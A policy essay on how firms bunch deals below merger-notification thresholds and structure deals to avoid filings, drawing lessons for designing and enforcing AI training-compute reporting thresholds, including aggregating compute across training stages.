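More mergers between competitors need not mean less competition. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepted that the higher threshold had increased merger activity but objected to the inference that competition had suffered. Wollmann had identified competitors by four-digit industry codes, which are much broader than the markets that matter in a merger case. Under this method, two funeral homes a thousand miles apart count as competitors. Stapp cited a study of 80 cartel indictments, which found that in 52 of them the official industry was at least 100 times the size of the affected market.

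Stapp also pointed out that companies might have had legitimate reasons to want more small mergers, such as lower regulatory costs or less risk that an agency would wrongly challenge a good deal. Lower costs do not easily explain Wollmann's comparison, because cheaper paperwork should have encouraged unrelated companies to merge too. A lower risk of wrongful challenge does fit the data, since only competitors run much risk of being challenged. The agencies blocked 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 a year after, which is too few to be conclusive. Wollmann himself had written that his findings did not favour one policy over another without an estimate of the harm.

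Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger*, forthcoming in the *Journal of Political Economy*, examines dialysis, which filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Patients need several sessions a week and rarely travel far for them, so a market may consist of two clinics in one town. This makes it possible to identify real competitors, which industry codes could not do. A clinic is worth about $4 million, and for most of the period from 1996 to 2017, a company could buy a competing chain of a dozen clinics without reporting the deal.

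About 4,000 clinics changed hands in those years, and the companies had to report only about half of these changes in ownership. Wollmann measured how much each purchase would concentrate its local market using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms. If firms with shares of a% and b% merge, the index rises by 2 × a × b. Merging two of ten equal firms adds 200 points, and merging two of three equal firms adds about 2,200.

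For reported purchases, the FTC's response closely followed this number. The agency left alone purchases that barely changed a market, and it made the buyer sell the clinic in up to 90% of those that would have created a very concentrated market. For unreported purchases, the rate of forced sales was close to zero at every level, even where the buyer ended up with a monopoly.

The unreported purchases hurt patients. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, sets most dialysis prices, so clinics compete on quality, and a clinic whose only rival has the same owner has less reason to keep quality high. After unreported purchases that substantially concentrated a market, yearly survival fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and the share of patients hospitalised rose by 4 points from 64%. Health outcomes had been stable before the purchases.

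Wollmann also estimated what would have happened if companies had reported every dialysis merger. In the model, patients choose clinics, owners choose quality, and exempt deals face the same enforcement rates that reported deals had faced. The estimated benefit is about $2.1 billion, mostly from patients living longer, and the estimated cost to the agency is about $10 million. These figures depend on the model and leave out the companies' filing costs, which would have totaled only $200 million even at $100,000 for each of the roughly 2,000 exempt purchases.

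One would expect to find harm in the dialysis industry because its markets are tiny and new competitors are slow to arrive. In the working-paper version, Wollmann (2020) describes how Kaiser, a large health company, spent nearly four years getting permission to open a clinic on the Hawaiian island of Maui, where another company had a monopoly.

Evidence from other industries is more mixed. *Mergers that Matter* (Feng, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) found that when a company bought a prescription drug that competed with its own, in a deal below the reporting threshold, the price net of rebates rose by 60% on average. For deals above the threshold, the increase was 12% and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the sample is small, since only about a quarter of the study's 152 deals combined competing drugs. The data also did not allow a proper size-of-person test, so the study used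 the higher American threshold as a rough marker, and some of the deals it counted as unreported may have been reported.

Hospital mergers are a counterexample. *In the Shadow of Antitrust Enforcement* (Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum, 2023) examines 558 of them from 2009 to 2016, using the government's own records of who had filed, which the other studies lacked. Prices rose by about 5% on average after a merger, with no sign of a larger rise after unreported ones. Brand and colleagues suggest that health insurers or others may have told the agencies about worrying mergers whether or not the hospitals filed. Insurers facing higher hospital bills have lawyers and a reason to complain, unlike most dialysis patients. If that explanation is right, a filing matters most where nobody else is both affected and well informed.

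*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) showed that some established drug companies bought innovative firms to shut down projects that might have competed with their own. A price study would also miss this kind of harm, because a drug that nobody finishes developing has no price to track. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) reports that some of these purchases were priced just below the filing threshold.

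Stapp's objection to the 2019 study was therefore fair. Later work has answered it for dialysis and, less firmly, for drugs, but has not shown that the typical exempt merger is harmful.

### Deals priced just below the threshold

Wollmann did not test for bunching in his 2019 study, partly because people favour round numbers. His data contain 293 deals at exactly $50 million, the threshold, but only 5 to 10 in each neighbouring $100,000 band. This concentration makes it hard to estimate how many deals would normally fall nearby.

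The threshold has moved every year since 2005, mostly to figures that are not round, which made it more practical to test how firms behave just below it. Kepler and colleagues, writing in the *Journal of Finance*, collected 19,886 American deals from 2001 to 2019 and measured how far each was from that year's threshold. They sorted the deals into bands $2.5 million wide and estimated how many to expect in each band by averaging the counts in the two bands beside it.

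| Band | Expected deals | Actual deals |
|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 121 | 176 |
| Just above the threshold | 141 | 96 |

The band below the threshold had 55 more deals than expected, an excess of 45%. This method probably exaggerates the excess a little, because each band's expected count depends partly on the neighbouring band. If companies move deals from above the threshold to below it, they raise the lower band's actual count and also reduce its expected count. Across different methods, Kepler and colleagues put the excess at 28% to 45%.

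To see whether chance could produce the same pattern, they tried 100 false thresholds within 25% of the real one. None produced as sharp a drop. They also found no drop among sales of hotels and real estate, which never need a filing, or when they applied the following year's threshold to each year's deals. The last test also offers some reassurance that the pattern doesn't come from deals clustering at round numbers. The threshold stayed at $50 million from 2001 to 2004, so shifting it by a year left it unchanged for three of those four years, and a cluster of deals at $50 million should still have shown up.

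A buyer who wants a price below the threshold has to persuade the seller to take less, and may do so through the terms of payment. Deals just below the threshold were more likely to be paid in cash, which is safer for the seller than shares. They were also more likely to include an earnout, an extra payment that depends on how the business performs after the sale, which gives the buyer's board some leeway in estimating the price. Among deals within 10% of the threshold, those with an earnout were 6 percentage points more likely to fall below it.

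Buyers in these deals also more often paid to extend the liability insurance of the target's former directors, and agreed to bear larger losses before they could claim against the seller for broken promises. The target's chief executive more often had a continuing role or other tie with the buyer (80% of deals just below the threshold, against 68% just above), while shareholders received a lower price. These terms all have ordinary uses, and some of the comparisons rest on only about a hundred contracts, but they are all consistent with buyers compensating sellers in ways that did not count towards the price.

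The bunching came mostly from deals between firms in the same industry. In the year after such a deal just below the threshold, average gross margins in the industry rose by 1.1 percentage points more than after a comparable deal just above it. Kepler and colleagues also looked at shop prices after three deals, which is little more than a case study. Prices rose after one deal just below the threshold but not after the other two.

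Other studies have found no bunching. There was none among the dialysis deals, which Wollmann attributed to the heavy penalties for deliberate avoidance. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, *Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis*, 2025) found none where both companies were publicly listed. This makes sense because a listed target's market price is public and its shareholders vote on the sale, which leaves little room to set a low price unnoticed. Buyers can adjust the price mainly when the target is private.

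Aggarwal and Baxamusa used the absence of bunching to compare mergers on either side of the threshold. If companies do not choose their side, mergers just below the threshold should resemble those just above it in everything except the duty to report. The researchers compared deals within $50 million of the threshold, then within $10 million, and also used the 2001 change. After unreported mergers, the combined companies spent less on research and equipment and produced fewer patents than after reported ones. The same was true of their competitors, whose share prices had also risen more when the merger was announced. A merger that only made the two companies more efficient should have hurt their rivals. The share price evidence is not conclusive, though, because a rival's shares can also rise when investors expect it to be bought next.

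In 2020 the agencies investigated only about 8% of the reported mergers within $50 million above the threshold. Aggarwal and Baxamusa argue that filing has such an effect even though few filings are investigated, because a company behaves differently once it has come to the agencies' attention. As evidence, they find that research and investment decline after unreported mergers by buyers that had not yet gone through a reported one, compared with unreported mergers by buyers that had.

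Together, these studies suggest that bunching is the smaller effect of a threshold. Kepler and colleagues found 55 more deals than expected just below the threshold over 19 years. Wollmann estimated about 3,240 extra mergers over ten years, most of which fell below the threshold without being adjusted to do so. The samples differ, so the ratio should not be taken literally, but a regulator who checked only for bunching would have missed most of the higher threshold's effect.

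Both counts also leave out deals whose price nobody published. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), Wollmann found no published price for about 60% of American mergers, and the number of these deals rose by nearly 50% relative to the rest after 2001. Lawyers had been advising clients that an announcement could alert the agencies to a deal they would otherwise miss. Wollmann worked out some of the missing prices from the buyers' accounts. If a company reports spending $60 million in cash on two acquisitions in a year, and the published price of one is $25 million, the other must have cost $35 million. Most of the prices he recovered were between $10 million and $100 million. Deals of that size would mostly have required a filing under the original rules but did not under the new ones.

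### Looking for bunching in training compute

An AI developer can get below a threshold more easily than a merging company can. A buyer who wants to pay less needs a seller who will agree. A developer planning a training run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP can train on 6% less data and finish at 9.9 × 10²⁵ without anyone else's consent. The loss in quality would be small, because models improve slowly with compute; researchers usually plot the improvement against tenfold increases.

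Whether a developer would cut its training data to stay below a threshold depends on what crossing it triggers. If the developer would only have to send a short notice, it might not give up even 6% of its data. Heavy duties, or an authority that can delay a release, would make the cut more attractive. Some bunching just below a demanding threshold is therefore reasonable to expect, and a regulator would want to know how much there is.

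The merger test needs many cases. Suppose that, without any distortion, developers would train an average of four models per period with compute between 9 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and that bunching adds 45%, as in the highest merger estimate. The regulator would then expect to see about six. But even without bunching, six or more would turn up by chance about one time in five. In the merger data, the expected number was 121, and 176 is far more than chance would plausibly produce. A 45% excess becomes moderately convincing, at two standard deviations, only when the number expected in that band without bunching is about 20.

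The regulator could wait for more runs or widen the band. Waiting would mean pooling runs from several years, and the industry changes so fast that these would reflect quite different decisions. A model of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, was among the largest in the world in 2024 and is unremarkable now. A wider band would include more models, but many would have nothing to do with the threshold.

A wide band may be unavoidable anyway, because compute figures are estimates. The merger bands were 3% to 5% of the threshold, but a price is usually known to the dollar. Under the EU's 30% margin, an acceptable estimate for a model that took 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be anywhere from about 6.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.24 × 10²⁶. Errors that large would spread a sharp peak below the threshold across both sides of it.

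Developers that estimate their compute can also get below the threshold without changing the training run, much as merging firms can with earnouts. If a developer runs 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 179 days and assumes that they achieved 42% of their peak speed, the total is 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40%, which is also plausible, it is 9.8 × 10²⁵. A regulator that had only the reported totals could not tell whether a developer had trained a smaller model or chosen the more convenient assumption. The logs would help it distinguish the two, because if developers were choosing convenient assumptions, the reported totals would bunch just below the threshold but the totals measured from the logs would not.

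Even genuine bunching can have innocent causes. Developers plan in round numbers of parameters, tokens and chips, so a budget of "just under 10²⁶" may reflect this habit, as a $50 million merger price may. Smaller models are also cheaper to run for customers. Anthropic has stated that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. One would expect this if the company were avoiding the threshold, but also if it were saving money or had found better methods. It would help to know whether those models used 9.8 × 10²⁵ or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, since a company avoiding the threshold would not need to go as far below it as the second figure.

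Following the merger study's use of false thresholds, one could also check whether models pile up just below 5 × 10²⁵, where no law applies. If they do, the cause is probably ordinary planning. Developers whom the law does not reach could serve as a comparison group, as hotels did in the merger study. If their models thin out at the same point as those of covered developers, the law is probably not the reason.

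### Using a change in the threshold

A before-and-after study does not need precise figures near the line, so it might suit AI better. Suppose the EU raised its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Models between the two would become exempt and larger ones would still be covered, as happened with mergers in 2001. A researcher would learn little from counting models, since companies will train them either way. The researcher could instead check whether developers of the newly exempt models stopped testing for dangerous capabilities, or protected the parameters less carefully, while developers of larger models carried on as before. If these precautions declined most for models with strong biological or hacking skills, that would parallel the rise in horizontal mergers.

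The comparison would be less clean than Wollmann's because a training run of a given size goes from frontier to average within a couple of years, while a $30 million company in 1999 was much like one in 2003. Developers might test later models of the same size less even if the law stayed the same, because they had already learned what such models can do. Some changes in the law are also useless as experiments. The American executive order, for example, lasted only fifteen months, and few if any models reached its main threshold in that time.

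Wollmann could study exempt mergers only because a commercial database kept listing them after the filings stopped. For AI, groups such as Epoch AI publish estimates of the compute used to train well-known models, but these may never include a model that a company keeps for internal use. Researchers also cannot count on developers to publish the figure. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute in March 2023, before any of these thresholds existed, so such secrecy has other causes, though a threshold may add to it.

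A regulator that wants to run either test therefore has to arrange in advance for records from both sides of the threshold. Filings alone would cover only the models above it, so they couldn't reveal a cluster just below. Developers could keep records, without having to file them, for every training run above perhaps a third of the threshold. Those records would include the planned parameters, data and compute, the date of the plan, and the reasons for any later change. They would also include logs of chip hours, utilisation and numerical precision, and the method used to calculate the final compute total.

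With such records, the regulator might need little statistical analysis. Kepler and colleagues had to infer intent from thousands of deals because they could not observe the price negotiations. Only a small number of companies train models near 10²⁶ FLOP, so an official could read the file for each run. If a company planned a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in March and reduced it to 9.8 × 10²⁵ in April, and the only event in between was a memo from the legal department, that case alone would be enough to infer intent.

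## Deals structured to avoid a filing

A company's reasons for staying below the threshold matter in American merger law. Under HSR Rule 801.90, the agencies disregard any arrangement that the parties adopted "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and apply the Act to the substance of the deal. Lawyers call such an arrangement an avoidance device.

To apply the rule, the agency first has to show that the companies chose the arrangement to avoid a filing. It then sets the arrangement aside, works out what the companies really exchanged, and compares that with the threshold. If a buyer pays $120 million for a company and gives the seller another $30 million for consulting that nobody expects to happen, the real purchase price is $150 million and both sides should have filed.

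### Parked shares

In the 1980s the size-of-transaction threshold was $15 million. An investor quietly building a stake in a $1 billion company reached it at 1.5% of the shares, long before the 5% at which securities law requires public disclosure. An investor who buys shares on the market must tell the target about the HSR filing, so filing would have revealed the plan to the target.

Some investors avoided a filing with the help of an investment bank, according to a 2026 review of the cases by the law firm HSF Kramer. The bank bought shares in the target under its own name. Together, the bank and the investor held more than $15 million in shares, but the HSR rules add up only what one "person" holds, and the two were separate persons. They also signed a pair of options under which, after a certain time, the bank could make the investor buy the bank's shares (a put) or the investor could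 make the bank sell them (a call).

In April 1988 the Department of Justice sued three such investors at the FTC's request: Wickes Companies, First City Financial and Donald Trump. It argued that the bank had been their agent and that they had therefore crossed the threshold without filing. All three settled, and Trump paid $750,000.

Beazer, a British construction company, used a partnership instead. In September and October 1987 it bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, an American chemical and construction company. It also formed a partnership with two financial institutions. None of the three held half or more of the partnership, so it had no parent under the HSR rules, and it was too new to have a regular balance sheet. Together, these facts meant that it did not meet the size-of-person test. The partnership then bought more Koppers shares, enough to exceed the threshold, without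 filing.

Beazer filed only when it made a public offer for the whole company. The offer closed in June 1988. The partners then divided the partnership's shares, and in January 1989 Beazer took over the two institutions' portions under options they had negotiated beforehand. The government sued in August 1992, and Beazer settled for $760,000. *Analyzing Whether an HSR Filing Is Necessary* (Leckerman, Wyant and colleagues, 2026) gives the length of the alleged violation as 152 days, so the settlement came to $5,000 a day, half the maximum penalty at the time.

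A cruder method is to skip the fair valuation that the rules require for assets. According to the government, Sara Lee did this when it bought some shoe-care brands from Reckitt & Colman without filing, although cash-flow projections shown to its own board implied a value above the threshold. Sara Lee paid $3.1 million to settle. The agencies then did not invoke Rule 801.90 for more than twenty years.

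### Canon, Toshiba and the staff's question

In March 2016 Toshiba was in financial trouble and wanted to sell its medical equipment business, Toshiba Medical Systems, to Canon. It needed to book the money before its financial year ended on 31 March, and there was no time to file and wait. The companies did this instead:

1. Toshiba set up a new holding company.
2. It reorganised Toshiba Medical's securities into 20 voting shares, one non-voting share, and options to acquire about 135 million ordinary voting shares for a nominal sum.
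3. Canon paid $6.1 billion for the non-voting share and the options. The holding company got the 20 voting shares for $900.
4. In December 2016, after filing and getting clearance, Canon used the options and took control.
5. Toshiba Medical bought back the 20 voting shares at a price fixed in advance.

For nine months, a company that had paid $900 nominally controlled a $6.1 billion business. The agencies pointed out that this company would lose nothing if the business shrank and gain little if it grew. Canon stood to lose or gain in those cases, so the agencies alleged that Canon had been the real owner since March. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba settled for $2.5 million each, together less than 0.1% of the price.

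FTC staff, quoted by HSF Kramer, then reduced the first step of the rule to whether the benefit that motivated the structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. A good business reason is no defence under this test. The staff accepted that Toshiba's wish to raise money quickly may have been legitimate and was not anticompetitive, but Toshiba got the money by 31 March only because it had not waited for clearance. If companies choose a structure to save tax and it happens to delay the filing, the benefit does not come from the delay, so the structure is not an avoidance device.

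A year later the staff applied the same reasoning to special dividends. Suppose a company is worth $145 million, including $15 million in the bank. If it pays the $15 million to its shareholders just before the sale, the buyer pays only $130 million, which is below the current threshold of $133.9 million. Earlier guidance had treated these dividends as outside Rule 801.90, but the FTC withdrew that guidance in 2020. Its staff said they would not assume that every special dividend was an avoidance device, but would ask whether the parties would have chosen the same form if they had not had to file and wait.

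The agencies can sometimes act before a deal closes. In November 2025 Novo Nordisk was trying to buy Metsera, a weight-loss drug company. Novo proposed to pay $6 billion upfront for convertible stock, with the cash going to Metsera's shareholders, and to file for clearance afterwards. The FTC wrote to both companies' lawyers that this resembled the Canon and Toshiba deal, and that firms could not escape review by "disaggregating an acquisition into multiple steps" and filing at the end. Pfizer, which had an earlier agreement with Metsera and already had clearance, bought the company instead. The FTC could send its letter in time because the bid was public.

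### Edwards and Genesis

The most recent case, which was not public, involved Edwards Lifesciences, a maker of heart devices. In 2024 Edwards wanted to buy JC Medical and JenaValve, the two companies testing a new type of replacement valve on American patients. According to the government's complaint, Edwards worried that a review of the first purchase would cause delays.

Genesis MedTech owned JC Medical. It valued the company at $125 million to $150 million and would not take less, but the HSR threshold was then $119.5 million, according to BCLP's *The Perils of Ignoring the HSR Act* (2026). Genesis and Edwards agreed that Edwards would buy JC Medical for less than the threshold and also invest in Genesis.

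| What Edwards agreed to pay | Amount |
|---|---|
| Price of JC Medical | $115 million |
| Later payments tied to milestones (estimated value) | $1.8 million |
| Investment in Genesis | $25 million |
| Total | $141.8 million |

Edwards signed and closed the JC Medical purchase on 22 July 2024 without announcing it. The next day it agreed to pay $945 million for JenaValve, which did not know that Edwards already owned its only competitor.

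The FTC learned of the arrangement with Genesis while challenging the JenaValve purchase, which a court blocked in January 2026. It found emails showing that Edwards and Genesis saw the purchase and the investment as one deal. Arnold & Porter's *FTC and DOJ Secure $12 Million Settlement for HSR Act Violations* (2026) adds that the term sheets for both went out in a single email, and that Edwards had written about keeping the deal "below the threshold". In July 2026 Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million, the FTC announced, the largest combined penalty so far for failing to file. Both companies deny breaking the law, and Edwards told MedTech Dive that it had complied.

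The legal maximum is now $53,088 a day for each company, or about $38 million each if the violation lasted from the closing until the settlement. Even that would be a small penalty for a company prepared to spend over $1 billion on the two purchases, if skipping the review had let it keep both. But the unreported purchase hurt Edwards in the JenaValve case, where the FTC cited the missing filing as an implied admission that Edwards knew the two purchases would raise concerns. For the next five years, Edwards must also give the FTC 30 days' notice before buying any stake, however small the price, in a company that sells or is testing this type of valve in the United States.

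### What companies may still do

HSF Kramer argues that companies may price a deal just below the threshold, even expressly to avoid filing. The benefit of such a price plainly comes from not filing, so the answer to the staff's question is yes, but the second step of the rule, which looks at the deal's substance, explains why the price is allowed. If the seller really accepts $133.8 million for a business it could have sold for $135 million, the substance is still a purchase for $133.8 million, whatever the agencies disregard.

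A buyer who keeps the price below the filing threshold takes a risk by giving the seller anything else to make up the difference. Edwards and Genesis would probably have been safe if Genesis had accepted $115 million and nothing more. The sweeteners that Kepler and colleagues found in deals just below the threshold, such as earnouts and jobs for the target's chief executive, are more ambiguous, because some may be ordinary terms and others may be disguised parts of the price.

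HSF Kramer gives two more examples that it considers lawful. In one, an investor agrees to buy $180 million of new shares from a company in two instalments. It buys $130 million at once, then files and gets clearance before paying for the other $50 million. If clearance never comes, the investor doesn't get the remaining shares. Canon, by contrast, paid almost the whole price before clearance. In the other example, two companies each take 49% of a new joint venture and an unrelated investor takes 2%. As with Beazer's partnership, the venture has no parent and no balance sheet, so it does not meet the size-of-person test and can buy a mid-sized business without filing. HSF Kramer thinks this is fine as long as nobody has arranged to take over the 2% later.

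Other lawyers are more cautious. Leckerman and colleagues note that the FTC office in charge of filings has said it regards any ownership arrangement designed to avoid compliance as a violation. They don't say whether the office is right, but advise that winning the argument may not be worth the disruption and cost. They also advise clients not to set a price that might look designed to fall below the threshold. Even a lawful price cut can lead to an expensive investigation, because the agency can't tell from outside whether the seller was paid the difference in some other form.

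### Nvidia and Groq

Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI models. Groq, a much smaller company, designed chips for running trained models. On 24 December 2025 the companies announced that Nvidia would license Groq's chip technology and hire many of its key employees, including its founder and chief executive, its president and its core engineers. Most accounts gave the price as $20 billion, although Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) put it at $17 billion.

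Either figure is more than a hundred times the HSR threshold, but the companies did not file. The licence was non-exclusive, so Groq could still use the technology and license it to others. The FTC has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset for HSR purposes, whatever it costs. Hiring people is not an acquisition either. Groq continued as an independent company with a cloud service.

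People in the industry call this a reverse acquihire, and it had become common in AI by then. A&O Shearman's *The HSR rollercoaster* lists Microsoft's deal with Inflection (about $650 million) and Amazon's with Adept (about $330 million), both in 2024, and Nvidia's with Enfabrica (about $900 million) in September 2025. Nvidia has also paid $6 billion to license technology from Poolside and hired 109 of its staff, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*.

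In February 2026 Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal urged the FTC and the Department of Justice not to let technology companies escape review in this way. On 19 March Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia's chief executive that the company had acquired Groq "in all but name". They quoted Rule 801.90 and asked why Nvidia had not simply bought Groq. Their best argument is that, although other companies are free to license Groq's designs, a licence is worth much less to them now that the people who would have improved those designs work for Nvidia. They added that OpenAI had been discussing Groq's chips as an alternative to Nvidia's, and that those talks ended after the deal.

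HSF Kramer replied that none of the warning signs from earlier cases was present. Those signs were:

- a party that buys on somebody else's behalf, as the investment banks did
- payment of nearly the whole price before clearance
- ownership that moves to different hands once clearance arrives
- a buyer that bears the risk of a business before it has filed
- a series of steps that would have required an earlier filing if the parties had taken them all at once

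The deal involved no hidden agent and no later step in which Nvidia would take over Groq. HSF Kramer concluded that applying Rule 801.90 to the deal would stretch the rule too far. The firm acknowledged that a licence might be non-exclusive in name only, for instance if the licensor dissolved after granting it.

The list of warning signs is less helpful than it looks. It comes from a handful of cases, most of which ended with the buyer owning shares that it should have reported earlier, so the signs are about timing and concealment. A reverse acquihire never ends with the buyer owning such shares, so it could lack all of these signs and still be a device to avoid a filing.

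The second step of HSF Kramer's argument is stronger. Even if an email proved that Nvidia chose this structure only to avoid a review, the agencies would still have to show that the deal was in substance something the Act covers. That will be difficult as long as the FTC itself holds that neither a non-exclusive licence nor a group of employees counts as an asset. The government would have a better case if it could show that only Nvidia could make practical use of the licence. Groq's survival weakens that argument, and The Next Web reported that the company was raising $650 million to rebuild.

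The Department of Justice has nonetheless opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny, and has sent the company a formal request for information, Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *New York Times*. Nvidia defended the deal as good for innovation and consumers. The department could seek fines, but The Next Web considers an order to undo the deal unlikely. The government could also challenge the deal as harmful to competition, whether or not the companies should have filed.

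The FTC could also change its rules to cover these deals. In March 2026 it asked for public comments on whether such deals should require a filing, and it later told a court that it expected to propose new rules by the end of the year. A&O Shearman thinks a final rule is unlikely before early to mid-2028. The FTC made a similar change for the drug industry in 2013, when it began requiring filings for certain patent licences that had not needed one. That change took effect 16 months after it was proposed.

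### Rules that add deals together

Aggregation rules require companies to add related deals together and compare the total with the threshold, regardless of why they split a purchase. The American version, HSR Rule 801.13, treats shares and assets differently.

A buyer of shares counts all the voting shares it will hold in the company after the purchase, including any it already had, however long ago it bought them. It generally counts the older shares at their current value. Suppose a buyer acquires three $60 million stakes in a listed company. If the share price doesn't change, it holds $120 million after the second purchase, which is below the filing threshold, so it needs to file only before the third. But if the first stake has risen to $75 million by the time of the second purchase, the total is $135 million and it has to file before that purchase.

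When a buyer acquires assets, such as factories or brands, it also counts those it bought from the same seller in the previous 180 days and still holds, plus any purchases it agreed in that time but has not completed. It leaves out earlier deals that needed their own filing. Suppose a packaging group buys one plant for $60 million on 2 February 2026 and a second, from the same seller, for $60 million on 4 May. On 6 July it agrees to buy a third for $60 million. All three deals fall within 180 days, so the total is $180 million. If both companies meet the size-of-person test, they have to file before the third sale. If they signed on 10 August instead, the February purchase would no longer count, the total would be $120 million, and they would not have to file.

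The EU's merger regulation uses a longer period of two years. If the same two parties make two or more deals within that time, the European Commission treats them as a single merger that took place on the date of the last one. Since the EU measures turnover, the buyer adds up the sales of the businesses it bought. Suppose the packaging group meets the other parts of the EU test and buys three businesses from one seller, each with EU sales of €100 million. Each business is below the required €250 million, but their combined sales are €300 million. The third deal therefore brings the first two before the Commission as well, even if they closed a year earlier.

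If the packaging group buys its three plants from three different sellers, neither rule adds the purchases together. This gap lets a company take over an industry one small competitor at a time, as happened with dialysis clinics.

Australia tried to close that gap when it made merger notification compulsory in January 2026. A buyer must also count any businesses supplying the same or substitutable products that it bought in the previous three years, whoever sold them. The scheme's main test initially covered deals in which the merging companies had combined Australian turnover of at least A$200 million and the target had at least A$50 million. Under that test, a buyer with sales of A$300 million that acquires three packaging companies in three years, each with sales of A$20 million, has to report the third because the three together have sales of A$60 million. The rule excludes targets with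 sales below A$2 million.

| Three purchases, each below the threshold | US rule for assets | EU | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seller, all within six months | Added together | Added together | Added together if the products are similar |
| One seller, nine months between purchases | Counted separately | Added together | Added together if the products are similar |
| Three sellers, all within six months | Counted separately | Counted separately | Added together if the products are similar |

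A wider rule also covers more harmless deals. An investment group that buys three unrelated businesses from one family over eighteen months may have to report all three in the EU, though neither side thought of them as one deal. Australian buyers have to track three years of small purchases and decide whether the products are substitutable. That is partly a judgement about competition, so applying the rule takes more than addition.

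### Proof of motive against a fixed formula

Companies and authorities can both apply an aggregation rule from the contracts. A company can add up its purchases before it signs, and an authority that finds an unreported third purchase doesn't need to establish intent. Rule 801.90 offers much less certainty. The FTC office that answers companies' questions about filing will not advise on whether the rule covers a particular deal, and refers such questions to the agency's compliance division. The companies in the main cases all settled, so courts have done little to clarify the rule's limits.

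Proof of motive is also hard to get. The FTC had unusually good evidence against Edwards and Genesis, but it found that evidence during a lawsuit about another purchase. If Edwards had bought only JC Medical, the FTC might never have found the emails. Companies may also leave less evidence as they learn from these cases. BCLP's advice to clients after the settlement included the heading "Do not create documents showing intent to avoid HSR filing". Some will take this as advice not to avoid filings, but others will take it as advice to keep their intent out of writing.

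However, a company can read an aggregation rule and plan around it. It can wait until day 181, buy through an entity that the rule treats as separate, as Beazer did, or move money into something the rule does not count. Rule 801.13 would probably not have covered the Edwards arrangement, because the $25 million bought non-voting securities in Genesis, and the rule counts only voting shares, assets and stakes in entities such as partnerships. There is nothing to aggregate in the Groq deal either, because neither the licence nor the employees count towards the threshold.

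A drafter therefore needs both an aggregation rule and a purpose test, but should rely mainly on the aggregation rule. It handles ordinary split purchases with little effort, and honest companies can tell from it whether they must file. The purpose test covers arrangements that the drafter did not foresee. In the packaging example, it would apply if the companies had agreed on all three plants in February and delayed signing for the third until August only to avoid aggregation. It should not apply if the buyer decided on the third plant in July and then took a few weeks to negotiate.

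The purpose test works badly once many companies use the same workaround openly. By 2026 reverse acquihires were a standard type of deal, and proving the motive behind each one would be slow even if the law were clear. Making them reportable by definition, as the FTC did with drug patents, would be simpler. The rule might cover any deal above the threshold in which a buyer licenses a company's main technology and hires, say, a third of its engineers within a year. Some buyers would then hire slightly fewer than a third, and the agency would still need Rule 801.90 for those that promised to hire the rest after the year ended.

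## Training runs split into parts

Developers normally train a large model in stages, so a reporting rule for AI has to add up the computation across stages even when nobody is trying to avoid a report. After pretraining, the developer may train the model further on a narrower set of documents, such as computer code, and then use reinforcement learning. A few months later, it may start from those parameters to make an improved version.

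Some of these stages can take place at another company. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes software for programmers, released a coding model called Composer 2. After users noticed references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice president said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from Kimi. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor had used Kimi K2.5 through a platform run by a third company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership.

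Cursor used ordinary methods for its own stages. It trained Kimi further on a large collection of code, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes, and then used reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its own software. There is no sign that the companies divided the work to escape a reporting rule. But Cursor's stages made up about three quarters of the total computation and Moonshot's made up the rest, so a rule that counted only one company's share would miss the other's.

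### One model from pretraining onwards

The European Commission accepts that it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, so its guidelines treat a model as starting at the beginning of the large pretraining run. Anything done to the model after that, by the provider or on the provider's behalf, belongs to the same model, whether it happens before or after release. The provider is the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name.

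Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, 3 × 10²⁴ for further training on code and scientific papers, and 2 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning. Each stage is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵, but the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the developer has to notify the Commission.

When the developer must notify depends on its plans. The Commission expects developers to estimate total compute before pretraining starts. If the developer plans all three stages, it knows then that it will cross the threshold and has at most two weeks to notify. If it plans only the first two, its estimate is 9 × 10²⁴ and it need not notify, but it must track its compute from then on. If it later decides to add the third stage, the two weeks start from that decision.

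Releasing the model does not restart the count. A company might argue otherwise, because a recital in the AI Act (part of its explanatory preamble) describes cumulative compute as covering work done "prior to deployment". But the Commission tells developers to monitor compute throughout the model's life. This seems the better rule, since a developer can easily bring a release date forward.

The guidelines are less clear about models that branch. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then makes a coding version and a medical version, using another 1.5 × 10²⁴ for each. The Commission would treat both versions as the same model, and their combined computation is 1.1 × 10²⁵. But each version was trained with only 9.5 × 10²⁴, and the medical version gained nothing from the coding stage. The Commission's general principle, that developers should count whatever contributed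 to a model's capabilities, supports the lower figure. A drafter could settle this by requiring developers to trace each set of parameters back through all the training that produced them, and to count each piece of computation once.

### Merged and inherited parameters

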